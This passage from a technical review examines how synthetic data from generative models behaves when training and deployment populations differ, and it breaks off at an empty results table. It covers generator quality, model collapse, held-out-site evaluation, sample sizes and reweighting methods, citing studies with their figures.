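They attribute this to inductive biases, the preferences for certain solutions that come from a network's design and training, but call the full reason an open question. Smoothness is probably part of the reason. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a synthetic image "cat" with a score of 3, where any score above zero means "cat". If the score can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the classifier will also answer "cat" for every image less than 3 units away. If the true rule changes just as slowly, those answers are all correct. The excess error is then no larger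 than the share of real cases that lie outside every such neighbourhood around a synthetic image. Odunlami and colleagues prove this limit but checked it only on artificial two-dimensional data.

The direction of the gap matters as well as its size. Another simulation gradually moved the synthetic data away from the real data. When the data moved along the boundary between the two classes, the typical network still did clearly better than guessing even after the synthetic and real data no longer overlapped. When the data moved across the boundary, one class disappeared from the training set, and the error quickly rose to the level of guessing. At one intermediate distance, the best training runs were close to optimal and the worst were no better than chance.

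### Better-looking images and worse training data

Synthetic accuracy can help to choose between networks trained on the same generator's images, as the 90 networks show, but it is a bad way to choose between generators. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen image generators from 2022 to 2025 to make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories, prompting with only the category's name. They trained a standard classifier on each set and tested it on real photographs.

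| Source of training images | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The synthetic test images came from the same generator as the training images. Across all thirteen generators, accuracy on synthetic images and accuracy on real photographs have a correlation of about −0.45. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's output has the second-highest synthetic accuracy and the lowest real accuracy. The decline in real accuracy over time is not perfectly steady, since the classifier trained on images from a fast 2023 version of Stable Diffusion XL scored 10.3%, nearly as low as the Qwen-Image classifier. But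 newer generators also did worse when Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained models to locate or outline objects.

The newer generators produce better individual images but a narrower range of them. Given just a category name, they tend to produce polished pictures with the subject in the centre and a plain or blurred background. A classifier trained on real photographs recognizes these pictures easily, but training on them gives a classifier no examples of the odd angles, clutter and poor lighting found in real photographs. Many of the weakest training sets had high density but low coverage.

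Fine texture was also poor, and image compression was not the only cause. Many generators work on a compressed version of an image, but when Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and restored the real photographs before training on them, accuracy on real photographs fell only from 73% to about 70%.

Newer generators improved considerably when the prompts were detailed captions of the real training photographs, although fine texture hardly improved. The decline therefore depends on the prompts as well as the models. The captions also add outside information, since they describe what the target images contain. Adamkiewicz and colleagues treat them as a best case, because someone who needs a fully synthetic dataset usually has no real images to caption.

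### Gains that come from target data

When the training and deployment populations differ, synthetic data has helped most clearly when the generator has learned something about the deployment population. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models to create extra medical images of underrepresented groups and conditions. According to Kulynych and colleagues, adding these to the real training images made classifiers more consistent across demographic groups and more accurate at new clinical sites.

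Kulynych and colleagues attribute the gain to the generators' training data, which included unlabelled images from the deployment setting. A generator can learn how scans or photographs from the new site look from these images and how each disease looks from the labelled source images, then produce labelled examples in the style of the new site. This relies on the disease looking much the same in both places, which unlabelled images can't confirm. A hospital that trained the same kind of generator only on source images should not expect the same benefit.

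Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, analyse how much synthetic data to use when the real training data come from the wrong population. Their model minimizes a weighted average of two losses, with a weight of λ on the synthetic data and 1 − λ on the real source data. Under several smoothness conditions, and leaving out constant factors, the expected loss in the target is at most the sum of four terms:

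- the lowest loss that this type of model could achieve in the target
- λ × W(target, synthetic)
- (1 − λ) × W(target, source)
- (1 − λ) × a penalty for limited real data, which falls as either the number of real records or λ rises

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the cases in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Raising λ puts more weight on the synthetic data's distance from the target and less on the source's. If the synthetic data are closer to the target than the source is, the limit on the loss keeps falling as λ rises. If they are further away, raising λ lowers the limit only while the last term falls by more than the weighted distance grows.

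A good generator fitted only to source data is about as far from the target as the source is, so the two distance terms sum to nearly the same total for any λ. The only remaining benefit is a smaller penalty for limited real data. Kulynych and colleagues likewise expect bootstrapped augmentation to have little more than this stabilizing effect.

Shidani and colleagues also derive a limit for kernel regression, a simpler type of model, in which the source and target can have different rules linking inputs to outcomes. With plenty of source data, that limit is lowest when

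synthetic records / real records = (source gap / generator gap)^¼

Each gap measures how far a rule is from the target's rule. When the gaps are equal, the formula gives one synthetic record per real one. When the source's gap is 16 times the generator's, it gives two. This fits the paper's practical advice to use between one and two synthetic records for each real one. There is little reason to trust the exact numbers, though. A related formula for a single population gave a ratio of 1.96 for one set of images, close to the best ratio in the experiment, but 0.12 after the pixel values were rescaled.

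The researchers tested the idea on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis, using a model that outlines the damaged areas. The source scans came from one research company, MIAC, and the target scans from another, NeuroRx. Synthetic scans from a diffusion model improved the results substantially when they closely resembled the target scans. When the researchers stopped the diffusion process halfway, which left the synthetic scans noisy, adding more MIAC scans instead could work better.

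The diffusion model was trained on NeuroRx scans, so here too the gain came from target data that the MIAC scans could not supply. The experiment supports this approach for a hospital that can train a generator on target scans but cannot share those scans or has few with expert outlines. It does not help a hospital that has no target scans.

### Combinations that the source never contained

A generator can also produce cases missing from its source data if it makes the right assumption about them. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They removed every blond woman from the training data but kept blond men, non-blond men and non-blond women.

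A standard diffusion model failed to fill the gap. All the blond people in its training data were men, so it learned male features as part of being blond. When the researchers asked it for blond women, some of the images showed people with beards.

Their method, CoInD, adds a training penalty that pushes the model to treat the two attributes as independent once the image is known. If X is the image, this means that

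log p(X | blond, woman) = log p(X | blond) + log p(X | woman) − log p(X) + constant

The model can then combine what it learned about blond hair from images of men with what it learned about women's faces from images of women with other hair colours. In an automatic check, its images matched the requested attributes 85% of the time, compared with 41% for the standard diffusion model.

Gaudi and colleagues generated 20,000 images with each model, divided evenly among the four combinations, and trained a classifier on each set to recognize blond hair. They compared the results with those published for classifiers trained on the real photographs.

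| Training data and method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Real, standard training | 87.0% | 4.0% |
| Real, best method for missing combinations | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| Synthetic, standard diffusion model | 90.0% | 55.8% |
| Synthetic, CoInD | 84.1% | 80.7% |

CoInD had the highest accuracy in the worst group, 24.9 points above the standard diffusion model, but the lowest overall accuracy. It may be the better choice if blond women are common in the target population or if errors about them are especially serious. Where they are rare, a model trained on the standard diffusion model's images would make fewer errors in total.

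The training photographs contained no information about how blond women look, so the improvement came from the independence assumption. The assumption works well for hair colour and sex because the two can vary separately in a photograph. Gaudi and colleagues restrict their method to attributes that do not cause one another. Many medical attributes do not meet this condition, since age affects disease and disease affects treatment. In the earlier example of a new drug that no old patient took, the assumption could give the wrong risk for old patients if the drug affects them differently. This error would be harder to notice than a beard on a blond woman, because the synthetic record would look ordinary.

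### Repeated training on generated data

Training each new generator on the output of the last creates its own population difference, known as model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and later generations become less and less varied. Suppose each generator is within a total variation distance of 0.02 of its own training data. With no real data, the distance from the original population can grow by 0.02 in every generation. If a share α of the training data is always fresh real data, the triangle inequality keeps the distance below 0.02/α, which is 0.2 for a share of 10% and 0.022 for a share of 90%. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), researchers broadly agree that collapse is unavoidable with synthetic data alone and that adding new data to the original real data is safer than replacing it. They disagree about how much real data is enough. *Stability and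 Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites work in which even a small reserve stabilized training, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small fixed shares are insufficient and that the amount required is larger than earlier research implied. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a 90% share of fresh data kept a diffusion model stable. Keeping all the old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). Fresh records from the source population can keep later generators close to that population, but they can't bring them closer to a different target population.

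## Evaluation designs that detect the problem

Developers usually test a prediction model by shuffling their records, training the model on most of them and scoring it on the rest. This random split cannot reveal a difference between the source and target populations, because both parts come from the source population. In the invented source population, 20% of people are old, and 20% of old people have the disease. Apart from chance variation, both figures also hold in the training and test parts. The score would be the same whether the disease rate among old people in the target population was 20% or 30%.

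Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that repeating the train-test split a hundred times only gives a steadier estimate for the wrong population. In their constructed example of three medical centres, accuracy is 93.0% when every centre's records appear in both the training and test data. When they hold out each centre in turn for testing, accuracy averages 76.7% (89%, 80% and 61% at the individual centres).

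A random split can also reward a model for learning what is peculiar to each hospital. One model in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) estimates a separate baseline for every hospital in its training data. With a random split, each test patient's hospital also appears in the training data, so the model can use that hospital's baseline. For 626 stays in 20 hospitals outside the training data, the model had no baseline and could use only the coefficients shared by all hospitals. More flexible models can learn hospital baselines even when they aren't designed to.

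### Choosing what to hold out

The test data should be new in the same way that the deployment data will be new.

| Held out of training | Estimates performance for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital | A hospital that supplied no training data | Participating hospitals may resemble one another |
| A region | A place with different patients and services | Many differences change at once |
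| A period | Later patients at the same hospitals | Recent outcomes may be incomplete |
| A demographic group | People missing from the source | The group still has the source's doctors and record systems |
| A combination of attributes | Cases such as old people taking a new drug | Few real cases to test on |

With synthetic data, the analyst has to keep the test hospital's records out of the generator's training data as well as the predictor's. If the generator has learned from every hospital, its output contains the test hospital's patterns. The same applies to any other step that learns from data, such as filling in missing values.

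Holding out a later period for testing is a problem when some outcomes from that period aren't known yet. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of loans that had already ended in repayment or default. Recent loans appeared in it only if they had ended early, so they drew their test loans from the first 24 months of the evaluation period. A hospital testing predictions of seven-year survival on last year's patients would have the same problem.

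Leest and colleagues also varied the size of the population difference. In twelve other datasets, they compared batches in which 40% and 60% of people came from outside the original population, then 30% and 70%, and so on up to 0% and 100%. A graded test like this shows whether errors grow steadily with the population difference or appear suddenly.

Holding out individual people is not enough if the site where they were recorded reveals the outcome. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) examines a dataset for recognizing Parkinson's disease from a person's walk. Two sites had only patients or only healthy controls, and site and diagnosis were almost inseparable across the dataset. A model could therefore score well on new participants by recognizing the site. Only one site, with just 35 participants, allowed a comparison between its own patients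 and controls.

Competing models also need to be tested on the same records. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of predicting antibiotic resistance, tested a model trained only on Stanford data using all eligible records from another hospital group, a median of 18,869 bacterial cultures. It tested models trained on pooled data from four sites, including that group, on a median of 3,729 of the group's cultures. Because the difference in cultures could affect the scores, the study also compared the models on identical cultures. However, it chose between versions of the pooled model by their scores at this same hospital group, so the chosen version's score there is not an independent test.

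### Why the number of sites limits the conclusion

Suppose an analyst tests a model at K hospitals with n patients each. The variance of its average score, as an estimate for hospitals of this kind, is roughly

τ²/K + σ²/(K × n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the model's true performance across hospitals, and σ reflects the random variation between patients. Adding patients shrinks only the second term, so the analyst needs more hospitals to shrink the first.

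In the example of three centres, a standard 95% confidence interval for average accuracy at similar centres would run from about 41% to above 100%, which is too wide to be useful. Testing a million patients per centre would not narrow it much, because the uncertainty comes from the spread between 89%, 80% and 61%. For the same reason, testing on two outside databases, as was done with TWICE, can show that a model loses accuracy somewhere but gives little information about its accuracy on a third database.

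*Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) held out each of eight research centres in turn, with 1,945 people in total. The model ranked survival times well at every centre, with a C-index (a version of AUROC for survival times) between 0.904 and 0.968. Its predictions of where each person's trajectory started were much less consistent. The share of variation they explained, R², ranged from 0.034 to 0.620 and was unrelated to centre size. If these eight centres were a random sample, a rough 95% prediction interval for a ninth would be 0.88 to 1.00 for the C-index. For R², it would run from below zero to 0.79, so a ninth centre could not know whether those predictions would be useful.

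An average can also hide groups of sites that behave differently. *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods* (2015) trains a model on each study and tests it on the others. Four lung cancer studies fell into two clusters, which an average over all pairs of studies would not have shown. An analyst should report every site's result, and give each site equal weight in any average meant to describe a new hospital so that one large hospital doesn't dominate it.

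### Comparing source, synthetic and target data

A full evaluation compares every pair among three sets of real or generated records. In this example, the target is the older, sicker population, and the generator has slightly lowered the high disease rate of old people.

| Comparison | Prevalence | Gap | What the gap contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic with source | 7.6% and 8.0% | −0.4 points | Generator error |
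| Source with target | 8.0% and 17.5% | −9.5 points | Population difference |
| Synthetic with target | 7.6% and 17.5% | −9.9 points | Both |

Developers usually publish only the synthetic–source comparison, which here looks excellent. Jang and colleagues made only the synthetic–target comparison for the Korean cancer records. For a prevalence, any two of the three gaps determine the third. For a distance such as total variation, the analyst has to measure all three because the errors can partly cancel.

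To measure the effect on predictions, the analyst trains one model on real source records and the same kind of model on synthetic records. Both then go through tests on real people from each population. Training on synthetic data and testing on real data is the design known as TSTR, but most TSTR results use test patients from the source. Here are invented AUROCs for the full design:

| | Tested on source | Tested on target | Loss |
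|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real source data | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Trained on synthetic data | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Cost of synthetic training | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

A standard TSTR test would show only the 0.02 performance gap between the real-trained and synthetic-trained models in the source population, which would suggest that the synthetic data are almost as good as the real data. In the target population, the gap is 0.08. The real-trained model's performance drops by 0.06 between the source and the target, and the synthetic-trained model's drops by 0.12, so synthetic training adds 0.06 to the drop. This could happen if the generator smoothed away types of patients that are rare in the source but common in the target.

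Training another model on real target records and testing it on other target patients would help explain the real-trained model's drop in score. If the new model also scored 0.74, the target's patients would probably just be harder to rank, perhaps because they are similar in age. If it scored 0.81, the source-trained model would be missing something it could learn from the target data.

A train-on-synthetic, test-on-real (TSTR) result is hard to interpret without a comparison model trained on real data. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), researchers generated chest X-rays of adults, but one of the real test sets included children. Poor results on that test set could come from unrealistic synthetic images or from the difference in age. A model trained on real X-rays of adults would have the same age gap, so comparing the two models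 would help separate these explanations.

When data from several real populations are available, the grid can have a column for each. *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation* (2025) runs transfer tests between a synthetic dataset and several real ones, after reducing all of them to the categories they share. Without that step, a difference in labels could look like a fault in the synthetic data.

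The target hospital often has no access to the source records, which is usually why it has synthetic ones. But the source hospital can train the real-data model, test both models on its own patients, and then send the models to the target hospital for the remaining tests. A trained model can reveal something about the people in its training data, so the source hospital would have to check for this before sending either model.

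### Scores, subgroups and sample sizes

Fidelity, prevalence, ranking and calibration should be scored separately, overall and for each subgroup that matters to the decision. Kuo and colleagues similarly propose separating descriptive, predictive and causal questions.

To estimate a prevalence p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

records chosen at random from the target population. For a margin of 2 percentage points around 10%, this is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0004, or about 860 records. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many. For a subgroup the same formula applies to its members alone, so a group that makes up a tenth of the target needs about 8,600 records overall, unless the analyst deliberately samples more of that group.

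Records from a few hospitals contain less information than the same number drawn at random from a region, because patients at one hospital resemble each other. Suppose the 860 records come from ten hospitals, with 86 from each, and the correlation between patients at the same hospital is 0.02. Each estimate then has 1 + 85 × 0.02 = 2.7 times the variance it would have with a random sample, so the records give only about as much precision as 320 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 2 points to 3.3.

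A test set large enough to measure a model's ranking may be far too small to measure its calibration. According to *powerROC* (2025), estimating the AUROC of an intensive-care mortality model to within about 0.05 takes at least 450 patients, 90 of whom die. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) uses a target width of 0.22 for the 95% interval around the ratio of observed to expected cases. At a prevalence of 10%, an interval that narrow takes roughly 2,860 patients.

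The same work uses results from eight British regions to predict how a model will perform in London before anyone tests it there. The differences among those regions give the planners a realistic range of possible results.

The grid needs even more data, because its main result is a difference between differences. If each of the four AUROCs came from a separate sample with a margin of 0.05, the added loss of 0.06 would have a margin of 0.10 and could be due to chance. Testing both models on the same patients removes much of this noise. The analyst should also train the generator several times, since synthetic datasets from the same method can differ considerably.

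### Simulated sites with known differences

When a model does worse in a new population, real data rarely show why, because many things changed at once. In a simulation, the researcher can change one thing at a time. Segal, Fieggen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Generalisation Gap*, built a simulator that first fixes the relationship between patients' characteristics and their risk, then creates simulated hospitals that differ by chosen amounts in prevalence, patients or that relationship.

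The main experiment simulated eight hospitals and gradually increased the differences between them in how strongly each characteristic predicted the outcome (concept shift). Four kinds of model were trained on 80% of the hospitals and tested on the rest. Logistic regression lost little AUROC at any setting. The other three models, which were more complex and based on decision trees, lost more as the differences grew, until the losses levelled off. They had probably learned patterns specific to the training hospitals.

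Only the strength of these differences changed between settings, so that change must have caused the larger losses. The experiment cannot show how strongly real hospitals differ, or whether they differ in this way at all. Segal and colleagues acknowledge that their data may lack unknown correlations and rare events found in real records. Each test used 20% of the eight hospitals, which is only one or two, and the researchers averaged just five trials. The complex models' larger losses don't make them worse choices, because they started with higher AUROCs.

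The same approach would work for a generator. A researcher could train it on some simulated hospitals, apply its output at others and compare the errors with the known differences between the hospitals. A failure would show that the method is vulnerable to a particular kind of shift, but a success would not rule out other kinds in the real target.

### Splitting patients by their similarity to the source

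Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, look for causes in real data by measuring how closely each new patient resembles the source patients. They use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. An autoencoder trained on source records reconstructs unfamiliar records badly, so the reconstruction error measures dissimilarity. The source hospital can share the autoencoder without sharing its patients' records.

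The researchers tested the method on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They treated each hospital in turn as the external population and used data from the other four to build a model that predicts death within 30 days. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death and 0 otherwise).

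The error was higher at four of the hospitals than in an internal test. The researchers then reweighted each external hospital's patients to resemble those in the development data. The gap shrank or disappeared at hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that the mix of patients caused most of it. More of the gap remained at hospital 5, where doctors reached the heart through the leg in 56% of patients, compared with 80–95% at the other hospitals. This difference in practice may not be the cause.

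A gap that remains after reweighting could mean that the model overfitted its training data, or that similar patients have different outcomes at the new hospital. The method can't distinguish between these explanations, and it can't detect a difference in a characteristic that nobody recorded.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also divided each hospital's patients into those similar to the development data and those unlike it. The error was markedly higher for the dissimilar patients at every hospital. Part of this difference may reflect how often they died. Death rates at these hospitals ranged from 2.7% to 3.9%, and a perfectly calibrated model that gives everyone the same risk has a Brier score of 0.026 at the lowest rate and 0.037 at the highest. If the dissimilar patients are sicker, their score will be worse even when their predicted risks are right. An analyst should therefore check AUROC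 and calibration in each group before attributing the higher error to the model.

### Changed patients or changed records

Neither of these designs can tell a change in people from a change in how their data is recorded. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because customers have lost interest, or because a database fault has replaced their activity with zeros. The data can look the same in both cases, but only the loss of interest makes customers more likely to cancel.

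The researchers simulated changes in the customers and changes in only their records, then tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, without using new outcomes. Reweighting assumes that the customers changed, while optimal transport, which matches each new record to an old one and uses the old record's outcome, assumes that only the records changed.

| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
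|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault deleted some activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right and did worse than no adjustment when the assumption was wrong. Information about the recording process, such as a log of which customers' records failed to load, can show which assumption is right. A hospital can check its codes, laboratory units and testing rules before it interprets a difference statistically. DISDE, the method that splits a loss into covariate and concept terms, would count many recording changes as concept shift.

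### Outcomes observed only for some patients

Selective labels, such as blood test results that exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test, can distort an estimate of a model's error even at the source hospital. Ulichney and Coston correct for this distortion and for covariate shift at the same time, using source patients with known outcomes and target patients whose outcomes are unknown.

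Let L be the model's error for a patient, let D be 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the probability of testing a source patient with characteristics x. The average error in the target is the source average of

[p_T(x)/p_S(x)] × [D/π(x)] × L

The first factor adjusts the mix of patients, and the second corrects for untested patients. Suppose the average error is 0.10 for young people and 0.30 for old people. Old people make up 20% of the source population and 50% of the target population, and source doctors test 60% of young people and 20% of old people.

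| Method | Estimated error in the target |
|---|---|
| Tested source patients, no adjustment | 0.115 |
| Adjusted for testing only | 0.14 |
| Adjusted only for the difference between source and target | 0.15 |
| Adjusted for both | 0.20 |

Only the last figure is correct. But it gives each tested old patient a weight of 12.5, compared with about 1 for each tested young patient, so a few unusual old patients could distort it. To reduce this risk, Ulichney and Coston's estimator predicts the error for every target patient from their characteristics, then uses the weighted source patients only to correct those predictions.

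One study tested its error estimator on a model trained at one eICU hospital and applied to three others with different patients. With simulated outcomes, for which the true error was known, the estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. With real laboratory results, it gave substantially higher error estimates for some outcomes than the unadjusted source data did. Nobody could check those estimates, because the untested patients had no laboratory results.

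The method still assumes that there is no concept shift and that testing depended only on recorded characteristics. In further simulations, violating either assumption biased every estimator, including this one. The method also estimates average error per patient, so it does not directly measure how well the model ranks patients, which AUROC does by comparing pairs. A hospital that can test a random sample of its own patients will learn more from those results, which require neither assumption.

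### Synthetic test sets

If real target data are scarce, a generator might supply the test patients as well. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method for this called 3S-Testing. The analyst trains a generator on the real test set, draws some characteristics, such as age, from what is known about the target population, and generates the rest of each record to match. The analyst then scores the prediction model on these records.

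The main test of 3S-Testing on a real population difference used seven kinds of model trained on American cancer records and estimated their accuracy on British patients. The average error of the estimates was 0.023 with 3S-Testing, compared with 0.258 using the American test set alone. Resampling the American records to match known British characteristics gave an average error of 0.180. Three methods that used the full British records except for the outcomes gave average errors between 0.201 and 0.249. 3S-Testing also ranked the seven models correctly.

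These results show that a synthetic test set can be better than an unadjusted real one from the wrong population. They come from one pair of countries, and the method assumes that the generated part of each record follows the same pattern in both. In the older, sicker population, for example, synthetic records of old people would still have the source population's disease rate. A model that predicts a 20% risk for them would appear perfectly calibrated, although the true risk is 30%.

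A synthetic test can also exaggerate a drop in performance. In *Train, Test, Re-evaluate*, Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan (2026) studied a camera system that detects workers' hands near a saw. They used an image generator to add gloves, jewellery and tattoos to the hands in real photographs. The table shows the mean average precision of a detector trained on real photographs. This score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed hands and false alarms.

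| Test images | Any box with at least 50% overlap | Average over stricter requirements too |
|---|---|---|
| Real hands | 0.867 | 0.617 |
| Real hands in gloves | 0.740 | 0.312 |
| Synthetic hands | 0.394 | 0.205 |

With the usual 50% overlap, the loss was 47.3 points on the synthetic test and 12.7 points on real gloves, so the synthetic test overstated the loss by a factor of about 3.7. With the stricter measure, the losses were 41.2 and 30.5 points, a factor of about 1.4. How much the synthetic test overstates the loss therefore depends on how precisely the system has to locate a hand.

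The two tests also measured different changes, since none of the real photographs showed jewellery or tattoos. Gloves already appeared in 911 of the 6,507 real training images. The researchers reused the original hand positions as the correct answers for the edited images, so a correct detection could count as an error if the generator had moved the hand slightly. They trained the detector only three times, and its scores on real gloves varied considerably.

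The same synthetic images were more useful for training. A detector trained only on them scored 15.2 points lower on real hands than one trained on real photographs, but training on both, then briefly on real photographs alone, raised the score by 8.7 points on real hands and 18.1 on real gloves. With three runs, neither gain was statistically significant.

*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in intensive-care data. For one generator, replacing real training data with synthetic data changed the AUROC for predicting death by only 0.003, while replacing the real test data changed it by 0.019. The researchers suggest that a model can adapt to smoothed data during training but not afterwards. They added penalties to another generator to match the real distribution more closely,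 and the change caused by synthetic test data fell to between 0.003 and 0.014.

They then used that generator to test models in 32 subgroups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. In each subgroup, they treated 80% of the real patients as the reference and the other 20% as the small test set that a hospital might have. Synthetic patients gave an AUROC closer to the reference than the small test set did in 72–84% of subgroups, depending on the dataset and task. For deaths in eICU, the average error fell from 0.075 to 0.050.

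This comparison favours the synthetic patients, because the generator was trained on the reference patients whose AUROC it was meant to reproduce. A hospital with only the small test set would not have those patients' data. The source and target populations were also the same, so the study doesn't show whether synthetic subgroups would give accurate AUROCs when the populations differ. Van Breugel and colleagues ran a fairer test for subgroups. Their generator learned only from the limited test data, and they used a large set of unseen real records as the reference. The synthetic data still gave smaller errors than the limited real data alone.

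Synthetic test sets are useful for estimating performance in small subgroups of a known population and for exploring how a different age mix might affect it. They cannot replace real outcomes from the target population, because a generator that was never trained on those outcomes can't show that they differ from the outcomes in its training data.

### A protocol

An evaluation needs pass marks chosen in advance. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, suggest at most a 10% divergence between real and synthetic distributions, and at most a 5% drop in sensitivity for under-represented subgroups. They don't specify how to measure the 10%, and a tolerable error depends on the decision, so these figures are better as prompts for discussion than as fixed limits. A hospital could proceed in this order:

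1. Name the target population, the decision and the subgroups that matter, and set the pass marks.
2. Compare how the source and target hospitals define, code and test for each variable.
3. Collect real target records with outcomes from as many sites as possible, and keep them out of all training and model selection. Allow about 860 for each prevalence near 10% that has to be accurate to within 2 points, and more for calibration.
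4. Compare synthetic with source, source with target, and synthetic with target, overall and by subgroup.
5. Train the same kind of model on real and on synthetic source data, test both on both populations, and score ranking and calibration separately. Repeat this with several runs of the generator.
6. If the target results are poor, split patients by their similarity to the source, and use simulated sites to check whether a suspected cause could produce a loss of that size.
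7. Use synthetic test sets to search for weak subgroups, and confirm any finding on real target patients.
8. After deployment, keep scoring the model on new patients, because the target population will change too.

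## Ways to correct for a population difference, and their limits

How far an analyst can correct synthetic data for a population difference depends on what they know about the target population. Under label shift, the target's prevalence is enough. Other corrections need more published totals, individual records or real outcomes from the target, and each relies on an assumption that the analyst can't fully check with those data.

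### Matching published totals

A hospital may know only what a census prints about its population, for example that half the people are old and half smoke. The analyst can then weight the synthetic records so that their totals match. Many sets of weights would do this. Entropy balancing chooses the set that stays closest to equal weights, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the weight of record i turns out to be

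wᵢ ∝ exp(ν₁φ₁(xᵢ) + ν₂φ₂(xᵢ) + …)

Each φ is a characteristic with a published total, such as age group, coded 1 for an old person and 0 for a young one. A program adjusts each ν until the weighted totals match the published ones.

Every characteristic multiplies the weight by its own factor, so the weights preserve the synthetic data's association between age and smoking. Suppose the two are unrelated in the synthetic records, but most smokers in the target are old:

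| | Disease rate | Share after weighting | Real share in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old smokers | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Old non-smokers | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Young smokers | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| Young non-smokers | 5% | 25% | 40% |

Both totals match exactly, but prevalence is 15% in the weighted records and 19.5% in the target. A published table of smoking by age would solve this, but it would not help if old smokers in the target also had a different disease rate.

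Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six hospitals who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. To train models for a broader population, they weighted the training patients towards the totals in a meta-analysis. They made a similar assumption about associations, that the covariance between each pair of characteristics is the same everywhere. The weighting improved calibration in most settings and barely affected ranking.

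They describe part of their weighting as a correction for concept shift. However, it gives the same weight to all patients in the same band of predicted risk, whether or not their cancer returned. It can therefore change each band's share of the patients, but not how often cancer returns within a band.

Bertsimas and colleagues also tested whether published totals could be used more simply, to choose a different model. Models were better calibrated at hospitals whose average outcome was close to that of the hospital where the model was developed. The correlation between the difference in average outcome and the calibration error was 0.80 for patients treated with surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

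### FRESH: matching published outcomes too

Trial reports usually give outcomes as well as patient characteristics. Fuller, Bertolini and colleagues (2026), in *FRESH*, use both to adjust a generator of individual patients. Their method has two stages:

1. Generate many patients, remove those the trial would have excluded, and weight the rest by entropy balancing to match the trial's table of patient characteristics.
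2. Keep those weights and adjust the simulated outcomes until they match the trial's published results.

If K₀(y|x) is the generator's probability of outcome y for a patient with characteristics x, the adjusted probability is

K*(y|x) = K₀(y|x) × exp(Σⱼ λⱼfⱼ(y)) / Z(x)

Here each fⱼ records whether the patient has died by a date for which the trial reports survival, and the program adjusts each λⱼ until the weighted survival rate matches the trial's. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program only has to draw new outcomes from the generator and accept or reject them, so the method works even if the generator's probabilities have no explicit formula.

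Because the λ values are the same for every patient, the published results determine overall survival, but the generator still determines how survival differs between kinds of patients.

Fuller and colleagues at the company Unlearn.AI first compared two treatments for advanced pancreatic cancer. Median survival was 11.1 months with FOLFIRINOX in one trial and 8.5 months with gemcitabine plus nab-paclitaxel in another, whose patients were in worse general health. The researchers matched simulated patients to each trial, then reweighted the gemcitabine group to resemble the FOLFIRINOX patients. This raised the group's median survival from 257 to 284 days, which accounts for about a third of the gap.

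Over the first year, the remaining advantage of FOLFIRINOX averaged 22 days of survival, with a 95% interval from −4 to 44 days. Even that advantage could come from unrecorded differences between the trials. Two randomized trials published in 2025 found longer survival with gemcitabine plus nab-paclitaxel, although they used a modified version of FOLFIRINOX and different populations.

The second case study is a better test because its forecast could be checked against real results. Fuller and colleagues forecast the control group's results in BREAKWATER, a trial for colorectal cancer with the BRAF V600E mutation. They matched simulated patients to two older trials that enrolled people with and without the mutation, kept the simulated patients who had it, and weighted them to match BREAKWATER's patient table. The calculation used no BREAKWATER outcomes, but those outcomes were already public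 when the researchers designed it.

| | Published | Forecast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
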